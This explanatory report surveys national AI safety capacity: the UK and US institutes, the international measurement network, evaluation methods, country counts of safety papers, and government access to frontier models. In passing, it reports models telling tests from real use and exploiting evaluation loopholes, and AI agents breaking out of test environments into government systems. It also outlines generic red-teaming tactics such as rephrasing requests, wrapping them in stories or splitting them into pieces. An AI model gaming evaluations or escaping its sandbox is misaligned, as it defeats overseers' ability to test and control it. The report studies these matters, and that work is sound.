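# National capacity for AI safety research and testing, and trust in foreign AI models

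## What is national capacity for AI safety?

National capacity for AI safety is a country's ability to find out whether advanced AI systems are dangerous and to act on what it finds. It includes the ability to test particular models and AI safety research, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Since November 2023, several governments have created or designated public bodies for this work, generally called AI safety institutes whatever their official names. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its tests as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network").

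Most governments will never build a leading AI model, but many have to decide whether to use one. Suppose a labour ministry in a country of twenty million people wants an AI system to answer questions from people claiming unemployment benefit. It is choosing between an American model available only through the developer's servers and a Chinese model it could download and run in its own data centre. Four engineers have six weeks to advise the minister. They can put a few thousand questions to each model and read the answers. They cannot establish whether either model would help a skilled attacker break into a power grid or has hidden behaviour planted in it, and they do not know what the developers found in their own tests but did not disclose.

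People who call such a country weak in AI safety may mean any of four things. The first is its inputs, which are researchers, money, computing power and access to models. The second is its activities, which are the research and testing that people do with those inputs. The third is its outputs, which are papers, software tools and test reports. The fourth is the outcome the minister actually cares about, which is the use of safer models that give claimants correct advice and don't help fraudsters.

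Any of these can exist without the next. A rich and well-staffed institute cannot test an unreleased model if the developer refuses to share it. Tests do not always lead to reports. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. Its staff may well have continued testing, but a foreign ministry cannot tell, and without a private channel to Washington it gains nothing from any tests. A published report protects nobody until a developer fixes the fault or a buyer rejects the model. Few laws require them to do so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

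Outcomes are also the hardest of the four to measure. If the benefits chatbot runs for a year without a scandal, the engineers will not know whether their testing prevented one or nobody tried to abuse it. Staff and papers are much easier to count, so comparisons between countries tend to use them.

### Where a model comes from, who tests it and who uses it

A model can be developed in one country, tested in another and used in a third. In late 2024, government testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch of the Network (2024). Anyone could download that model, so it could potentially be used in any country. The labour ministry might likewise have a model from China, a test report from Britain or the United States, and users who speak neither Chinese nor English.

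In such an arrangement, the developer knows how it trained the model, the tester knows how the model behaved under particular conditions, and the ministry knows the benefit rules, the local languages and the people who will use the system. None of the three can easily stand in for the others. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the Network have agreed that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and that evaluators should therefore consider languages and cultures. A careful test in English leaves open whether the safeguards work in other local languages and cultural settings.

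A country's safety capacity is also distinct from the safety of its companies' models. The United States is home to several of the leading AI developers, yet its government testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Britain is much less known for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Similarly, if testers find that a Chinese model readily answers dangerous questions, they learn something about that model and perhaps about its developer's priorities, but very little about how good China's safety researchers are.

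### What testing a model involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. The four engineers would probably start with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks run automatically. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines automated evaluation by its repeatable methods and by scoring without direct human judgement of each item. Often a second language model does the marking. Automation makes it easy to put the same thousand questions to both candidates.

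It also brings problems, which the Network (NAAIMES) set out in its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). A benchmark becomes "saturated" when the strongest models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Contamination is harder to spot. If the questions were on the internet when a developer gathered its training data, the model may have learned the answers, in which case its score will overstate how well it does on new questions. One remedy is a held-out test, which the tester keeps private so that no model can train on it.

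A ministry that reads the result of a held-out test, however, cannot inspect the questions, so it has to take part of the result on trust. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, the Canadian institute proposes that testers share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. It pairs this standard with what it calls selective disclosure. As AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument, testers should explain their purpose and methods but withhold material such as chemical-weapons questions or working attacks on a model's safeguards.

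Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a programming task when it has one attempt and no tools might succeed with ten attempts and a place to run its code. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation will cause a tester to miss abilities that the model has. A tester can also tune prompts so closely to one set of questions that the score reflects only performance on those questions. Under the guidance, testers should always mark all models' answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on what they want to know, since a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do.

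The ministry needs two kinds of test, because the same model can do badly on one and well on the other. One uses strong elicitation to find out what a determined criminal could extract from the model. The other uses ordinary conditions, with short, badly spelled questions and no second attempt, to find out what an ordinary claimant will get.

Besides measuring what a model can do, testers check its safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. They do this by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. They might rephrase a forbidden request, wrap it in a story, switch to a less common language, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

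The value of safeguards depends on who holds the model. The developer of a closed model, such as the ministry's American candidate, keeps the trained parameters (the "weights") on its own machines, and customers send it questions. It can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. But it can also change the model after the ministry has tested it or cut off the service, and claimants' questions go to its servers. An open-weight model, such as the Chinese candidate, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The ministry could keep its data in-house and test the exact version it will use, and outside testers can examine the model without permission. But a criminal can download the same weights and train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A good red-teaming result for an open-weight model is therefore some evidence of how it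 will behave with the ministry's claimants, but almost none of how it will behave after someone deliberately alters it.

Claimants would also be using a system built around the model. The ministry would add instructions, a search tool for its benefit rules, and perhaps its own filter, any of which could introduce or catch an error. A foreign report on the model alone, however good, does not cover these additions. The Singaporean institute has written guidance on testing whole systems in realistic conditions, which AISI lists among the Network's recent publications.

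The Network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of ability, that use existing benchmarks, so it will not close these gaps for the engineers. NAAIMES expressly leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, studies of whether AI makes a person better at a harmful task, and the interpretation of results. A team could follow every step and still not know what a score of 83% means for someone about to lose their benefit. The French institute, INESIA, offers advice that is more useful to a small team. By AISI's account, it recommends first settling which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where they find something.

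Testing has become harder as models have advanced, even for well-equipped testers. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and testers could miss dangerous abilities before a model is released.

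### The institutes, the Network and their names

Governments began to build this capacity at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On the summit's second day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was to test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. One reason, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was that developers should not be "marking their own homework". The United States announced an institute at the same summit. TIME reported a year later that both institutes were meant to give each government the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models for itself.

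Britain and the United States created new bodies for AI safety work, while the European Union and Singapore gave it to existing ones, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the think tank CFG. CFG considered the EU's AI Office an outlier because it also enforces law, and so doubted whether the office was a safety institute at all.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union declared a shared ambition to link these bodies. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is not binding, refers to strengthening one another's "research, testing, and guidance capacities" and to exchanging evaluations and information about models "where appropriate". The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the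 European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not members, while Kenya was a member although it had not signed. China had not signed and was not a member. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described themselves as technical organisations. One of their four priorities was a common approach to interpreting tests, which their guidance of July 2026 leaves aside.

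Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the existing focus.

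AI Now, an American research institute critical of the change, read it as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, citing the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. Kyle's assurance is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch announcement, which clearly put bias within the remit. There is little sign of a retreat on the most extreme risks, however. In a statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister still warned of dangers from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them, and promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

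The US went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that censorship and regulation had for too long passed as national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's duties, which include evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessing both American and adversaries' AI systems, studying the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for backdoors in adversaries' models. CAISI was also to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In a Harvard Kennedy School commentary, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. The list of duties partly supports that interpretation,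 though it still includes testing for severe misuse. The difficulty for the labour ministry is that the body best placed to examine its Chinese candidate now had an explicit brief to advance the interests of the American candidate's home country. This doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want to see its methods as well as its conclusions.

In 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). We can probably infer little about its testing from this change. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. A change in the chain of command may matter more. Two former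 officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had become the centre's informal supervisor. Critics fear that this could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more prominence and money.

The Network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and linked the Network's work to public trust and adoption. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted it as a shift from a narrower concern with safety institutions to rigorous, comparable measurement. Governments that disagree about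 regulation can agree more easily on measurement, which may be part of its appeal. The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean member bodies still had "safety" in their own names in July 2026.

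## How much AI safety research does each country publish?

The United States publishes more AI safety research than any other country, and China comes second, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In ETO's current table, the United States has 11,829 articles for 2019 to 2024 and China has 6,772. The order has stayed the same through three releases of the data, but the size of the American lead has changed. Other reasonable definitions of the field put China ahead or far behind.

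### How the count works

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The articles come from five sources, including the large open databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus. The same paper often appears in several sources, so software merges records that agree on enough details, such as title and year.

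One statistical model then identifies the AI papers, and another identifies the safety papers among those. To build the safety model, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. They developed 83 rules of thumb, most of them based on particular words, venues or dates. They applied these rules to the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones, and trained the safety model on the resulting labels.

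The papers were marked using a broad definition. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* covers any research aimed directly at making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes research on alignment with human values, bias, explainability, robustness to unusual inputs, and user training. For example, a paper on why a medical AI misreads scans from an unfamiliar hospital would count. The definition leaves out most work on public policy and privacy, so a paper arguing that governments should license AI developers probably wouldn't count. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that some people in the field objected to expanding "AI safety" to include problems such as bias, while others welcomed it.

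People disagree about individual papers even when they share a definition. When other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. By ETO's own check, about 27 of every 100 papers the classifier accepts are not safety research, and it misses about 20 of every 100 that are. These errors partly cancel, so the world total is probably only about 9% too high. A single country's count could be much further off if its researchers work mostly on borderline topics, and the documentation gives error rates only for the sample as a whole.

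The last step is to assign papers to countries. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the dashboard that displays the results, an article counts once for each country where at least one author lists an organisation, regardless of the authors' nationality. A paper by two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo adds one to the American count and one to the Japanese count.

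Counting a paper in full for every country with an author on it benefits countries that collaborate a lot. A country with one of a paper's ten authors gets the same credit as the country with the other nine. In 2019, according to CSET, joint American and Chinese papers made up 24% of both countries' highly cited AI publications, and each of those papers counts in full for both. The choice of counting rule can also change how countries rank. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, found Britain ahead of China by 79 papers to 60 when any author counted, but China ahead by 51 to 47 when only the first author counted.

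### The figures for 2019 to 2024

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
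| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19% |

All but the last column come from ETO's AI safety page. The shares imply a world total of about 56,000 articles.

Germany, Britain and India rank third, fourth and fifth, but their totals are so close that the order means little. Germany leads Britain by 117 articles, or about 5%, which is well within the classifier's error, and Britain was ahead in earlier releases. India is just behind both, and its output is growing much faster.

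"Highly cited" refers to the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, which ETO covers in a second country table. Two checks confirm that the table covers this tenth. Its shares imply a total of about 5,500 articles, roughly a tenth of 56,000. The second table on the Almanac's autonomous systems page also gives the United States and China 26% each, with averages of 143 and 120 citations. These match the figures for the most-cited tenth in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

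About 14% of safety articles from both the United States (1,643 of 11,829) and China (916 of 6,772) are highly cited, so the United States has more highly cited articles mainly because it publishes more. Its highly cited articles also average more citations, at 235 compared with 172 for China's. Australia has the highest share of highly cited articles in the table, at 19%. Singapore's share is at least 17.7%, because it has 165 highly cited articles and, being outside the top ten for volume, at most 931 safety articles in total.

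India's AI safety papers have a low average of 13 citations, partly because most are recent and have had little time to attract them. But age cannot explain why only 4% (100 of 2,327) are highly cited, because that measure compares each paper with others from the same year.

High rates also need some caution. Only India's is clearly below 10%, which looks odd for a measure that picks out a tenth of the world's papers. This is partly because joint papers count for each co-author's country, so a highly cited paper from California with one co-author in Sydney also raises Australia's rate. The other reason is probably that papers for which ETO has no country seem to attract fewer citations. The ten leading countries' shares add up to about 57% of all safety articles but 74% of the highly cited ones.

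### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

China accounts for 12% of the world's AI safety papers but 25% of all AI papers. According to ETO, Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles between 2019 and 2024, and American organisations to 261,681. Safety makes up about 1.5% of Chinese AI research and 4.5% of American AI research. The share is 3.9% in Germany, 3.2% in Britain and 1.2% in India, and the world average is about 3%.

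China publishes a lot of safety research, but safety is a small part of its AI research. The number of papers is useful to someone looking for safety researchers to work with, and China's 6,772 is more than the total for Germany, Britain and Canada. The percentage is a rough guide to a country's priorities, because it depends as much on how many other AI papers the country publishes as on its safety work. For example, State Grid, China's electricity network operator, is among the ten companies that publish the most AI research in the world. If it doubled its output of AI papers on power lines, safety's share of Chinese AI research would fall even if the number of safety papers stayed the same.

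### Why the American share has halved

The United States' share of the world's AI safety papers was 40% in ETO's first release (April 2024), 30% in the second, and 21% in the current one.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (implied) |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | about 12,000 (implied) | about 13,500 (implied) | 11,829 |
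| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | about 3,600 (implied) | about 5,400 (implied) | 6,772 |
| American share of highly cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of highly cited articles | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The first two columns come from two Emerging Technology Observatory publications, *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. American safety research is not collapsing, though a quick reading of the top line could give that impression.

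The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 in the second release to 11,829 in the third because ETO changed its records. Both releases cover six years and differ only in that 2024 replaced 2018. American output was growing, so the number should otherwise have gone up.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the publications in the corpus. ETO also introduced new software to identify each author's organisation and country. This added 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected others, and reduced some publication counts. Losing 7% of American papers would take 13,500 down to about 12,600, so dropping the database could explain perhaps half of the fall in the American count. It should not have changed the American share, because ETO found that the loss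 was fairly even across regions and fields. The corrected affiliations could have changed both the number and the share.

Missing affiliations also lower countries' measured shares. If ETO cannot tell where a paper's authors work, it includes the paper in the world total but does not count it for any country. For example, if Americans wrote 40 of every 100 papers and a quarter of all papers lost their country information, the American share would drop to 30%. The ten leading countries add up to about 57% of safety articles. Japan, in tenth place, has 931, so it would take about 26 more countries publishing as much as Japan to account for the other 43%. A good part of that 43% must therefore be papers with no recorded country, and the true American share is probably well above 21%.

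The problem seems to have grown between the first release and the second. The total rose by about 15,000 articles, but American, Chinese and European authors account for at most 38% of the increase, compared with 71% of the articles in the first release. Growth in India and elsewhere can explain only part of that gap. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, and each release adds a new year.

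There has also been real change. The best evidence comes from ETO's current release, which applies one method to every year. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, and American output by 66%. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 3.3 safety papers for every Chinese one in 2019 and only about 1.2 by 2024. The 2024 ratio is rough because the newest data are incomplete, but the missing papers would have to be split very unevenly between the two countries to produce a change of that size.

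The published figures are not enough to separate exactly the effects of better records, missing countries and real change. That would require recounting the same years under both versions of the corpus. But the American decline extends beyond safety. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* put the American share of highly cited papers in all AI research at 36% and China's at 31%. The shares are now 24% and 33%. A loss of interest among American safety researchers in particular would not explain this wider decline.

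### Other boundaries give other rankings

The definition of safety matters even more than the records. ETO's safety definition includes research on inputs designed to fool an AI system. The Almanac also has a separate page on adversarial machine learning, which covers such attacks and defences against them. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* gives China 8,984 articles (27% of the world total) and the United States 6,064 (18%). China also leads among highly cited papers, by 32% to 26%. China has more articles in this field than in the whole of AI safety, so at least 2,200 of them fell outside ETO's safety category despite their subject.

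The United States leads China in bias research, which the safety definition also includes. *Whose fairness?* found 389 papers with American authors and 60 with Chinese ones, a ratio of more than six to one. The American lead is less than two to one on safety overall, and the United States trails China by two to three on adversarial machine learning. A country's rank in "AI safety research" therefore depends heavily on how much of each topic the ranking includes.

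The choice of database can also reverse the order. For AI research as a whole, Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence*, which uses the Dimensions database, put the United States ahead of China by 30% to 18% for the decade to 2023. ETO has China ahead by 25% to 14%. The difference in periods can't fully explain this, because Digital Science counts about 772,000 papers for the United States, nearly three times ETO's figure. It evidently defines AI much more broadly.

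Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts far fewer Chinese papers than ETO because it focuses on the risks of frontier models and leaves out safety research on smaller ones. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) included papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, mostly on large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. It found nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months. ETO's count for China averages 94 a month over 2019 to 2024. Most of the Chinese safety research that ETO counts is therefore on other topics, such as making ordinary image classifiers more reliable.

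Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counts 57 Chinese papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It lists 28 key research groups, up from 11 in the 2024 edition, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. If the rules for inclusion stayed roughly the same, monthly output has almost quadrupled in two years. The rise since June 2025 is less certain, since a conference deadline can easily raise the count for a single month.

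Concordia AI's figures are more useful than ETO's for readers concerned about frontier models, but they cover only China. Judging whether 57 papers a month is a lot would require counting American or British papers by the same rules. ETO's American figures are not comparable because ETO counts papers differently.

Some of the disagreement comes from terminology. Concordia AI points out that the usual Chinese term for AI safety (人工智能安全) also covers AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack and theft. Concordia AI tries to separate the two and leaves out topics such as the theft of model weights, but a Chinese ministry reporting on its country's research under that term could honestly include them.

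### What paper counts leave out

Research published only in Chinese is the biggest known gap in ETO's comparison. The Almanac requires an English title or abstract. A paper written in Chinese with an English abstract can qualify, but only if the corpus includes the journal, and ETO says it has lost access to many Chinese sources. ETO therefore understates China's output, though its data can't show by how much. A similar language restriction affects widely used charts of all AI research. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2025) used CSET counts that included papers in both English and Chinese, while its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses newer counts limited to English titles and abstracts. Anyone who joined the two series could mistake the change in language rule for a change in Chinese research.

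Company safety research is also hard to count. The ten companies with the most safety papers in ETO's table include the German engineering firm Bosch, with 93, and Baidu, with 76, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their safety work on their own websites, which a collection of scholarly articles may not cover, and every company keeps some work private. Chinese developers disclose little about particular models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models from nine Chinese companies and could match a published safety result to only 31. Only nine of those models had the result available by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately. The study did not cover American companies, so it does not show whether the paper counts miss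 more Chinese or American work.

Paper counts also miss useful safety work that takes other forms. Shanghai AI Lab built OpenCompass, a platform for testing AI models that was already widely used when *Chinese AISI Counterparts* described it. A paper about such a platform adds one to China's count, no matter how many people read the paper or use the software. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a tool for auditing the security of AI agents and the disclosure and repair of a software flaw, which probably protected more people than most papers do.

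Citations are a limited measure of a paper's quality because they show that other researchers noticed it, but not that its findings are correct or that any developer used them. Large research communities also cite their own members, and popular topics attract more citations. In 2024, Concordia AI instead checked whether the senior authors in its 11 key groups had won best-paper honours or ranked among the most cited scientists in their fields, and found that eight groups had at least one who did. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and lagging, and they describe researchers' past careers more than their current safety work.

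### Why use the counts at all?

Paper counts are still among the few measures that treat dozens of countries in the same way, and some of the differences are too large for errors to explain. The United States has nearly 13 times as many safety articles as Japan. No plausible classifier error would close that gap, though one could easily reverse the order of Germany and Britain. Growth rates within a single release are also fairly informative, because a flaw that affects every year equally does not change them.

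Outsiders can also check part of the work. The full corpus is private because commercial providers own some of the data, but Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for a companion dataset explains how to apply its safety labels to OpenAlex, which is open to everyone. A critic who thinks each country should get only fractional credit for a joint paper, or that bias research shouldn't count as safety research, can recount the papers that way. Few other national comparisons in this field allow this much checking, including the composite indices that mix research figures with other indicators.

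ETO warns against using the Almanac alone to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind". The labour ministry's engineers need people who have already studied how chatbots fail in the engineers' own language, and an index of papers is a reasonable place to find them. They don't need to rank countries for this, because a university group with three relevant papers and time to answer an email would help them more than a high national total.

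## Which governments can test advanced AI models?

Any government with a few capable engineers and enough computing power can test an open-weight model. To test the most advanced closed models thoroughly and before release, a government needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Britain and the United States rely on consent. The European Union has a law, but its power to enforce that law on developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Most other members of the Network have small institutes or teams drawn from existing organisations, and Kenya joined without an institute of its own.

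### What a government needs

Governments struggle to recruit skilled staff because AI companies want the same people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls technical staff UK AISI's most critical asset and credits the institute with recruiting top talent on lower salaries than companies pay. The American centre has struggled to keep a director. According to ABC News, the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

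Testers need technical knowledge of how models are trained and evaluated. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on a Shanghai AI conference, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that they must understand, among other things, how the settings that control a model's answers affect its scores, how safety training changes its other abilities, and how test questions leak into training data. He argues that organisations which build advanced models acquire knowledge that outside testers can't easily match. If so, the best-qualified tester in a country may also be a competitor of the companies it tests.

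Computing costs depend on the kind of test. A few thousand short questions cost very little, but long tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools, can be expensive. Suppose a tester sets 200 long tasks and allows a model ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That makes ten billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at $5 per million. Testing ten models on twenty such sets of tasks would cost $10 million, the American centre's entire annual budget. Real prices vary widely, but with costs like these, a small institute has to choose its tests carefully.

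Test software gives each model the same tasks, records what the model does and marks the results. When the model can run code, the software also has to contain it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, mentions recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A government that tests hacking ability on an ordinary office network could cause a similar incident.

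Testing models on some subjects also requires secure facilities. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work, a tester needs a chemist who knows the right answer, and neither that answer nor the marking guide can be stored on a shared drive. Unreleased models need protection too, because a thief who copied the weights would have the developer's most valuable product.

The last practical requirement is access before release. If a tester finds a serious fault at that stage, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it. This matters most for open-weight models, which the developer cannot recall once they are released. But before release, even an open-weight model is stored only on the developer's computers, so a government needs permission or legal power to see it.

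### Why consent matters less for open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government can test the model in private, examine its internal calculations, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The government can do all of this without the developer's consent or knowledge.

The main obstacle is hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has only 640 gigabytes, so a government would need at least two servers to test the model, or a compressed copy that might behave slightly differently. Most governments can solve this by renting servers, as long as they trust the company that owns them.

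An outsider can usually buy access to a closed model after its release, as any customer can. That is enough to test how the model responds to ordinary users, but not to determine what it is able to do. If the model refuses to explain how to attack a water plant, the tester can't tell whether it has the knowledge to do so. The developer may also block the tester's account for asking, and it receives every question, so a secret test may not stay secret.

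A cooperative developer can remove most of these difficulties by supplying a version of the model without safeguards, lifting the usage limits and promising not to keep the test questions. Triolo says the deepest tests also require access to the model's internal activity, its design and saved versions from different stages of training. Few companies would give all of that to a foreign government.

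A government without such cooperation can still learn something about closed models by testing open ones. The AI Security Institute, which tests both kinds, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. A country that can test only open models can therefore roughly estimate what the best closed models could do about half a year ago, at least in hacking, but it has to rely on others for information about the newest closed models.

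### Britain and the United States

UK AISI has one of the longest records of government testing. DSIT, the British science department, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

UK AISI has no legal power over developers. Rost (2026) explains in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers set it up by their own decision, without an act of Parliament. It cannot force a company to disclose anything, change a model or delay a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

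The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The two companies had just released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But Britain had been testing American models before release for some time, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or officials had not applied it strictly.

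On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Though short, it covered the period right after three important releases, and it showed that UK AISI needs the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies.

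The British government once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The list also included the lack of any power to halt a release and of any duty to report incidents.

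A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It could also require companies to report when they refuse access, which would cost little and would help Parliament judge how well the voluntary system works. But the committee itself notes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model, a British law could block its sale in Britain but probably couldn't secure access for British testers. Companies that now share more than the law would require might also cut back to the legal minimum.

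The American government has far more influence over the leading developers but spends much less on its testing centre. Its formal arrangements are also voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced American models. The White House had still not published it a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

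"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government with that power could presumably get a model tested. But this influence depends on who is president, and outsiders cannot check the terms. A bill that a House committee approved in June would give the centre a firmer basis by writing it into law and authorising its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

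### The European Union's legal powers

The EU has gone further in law than Britain or the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission works through its AI Office, and the Act gives it four main powers:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It may do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU.
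- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

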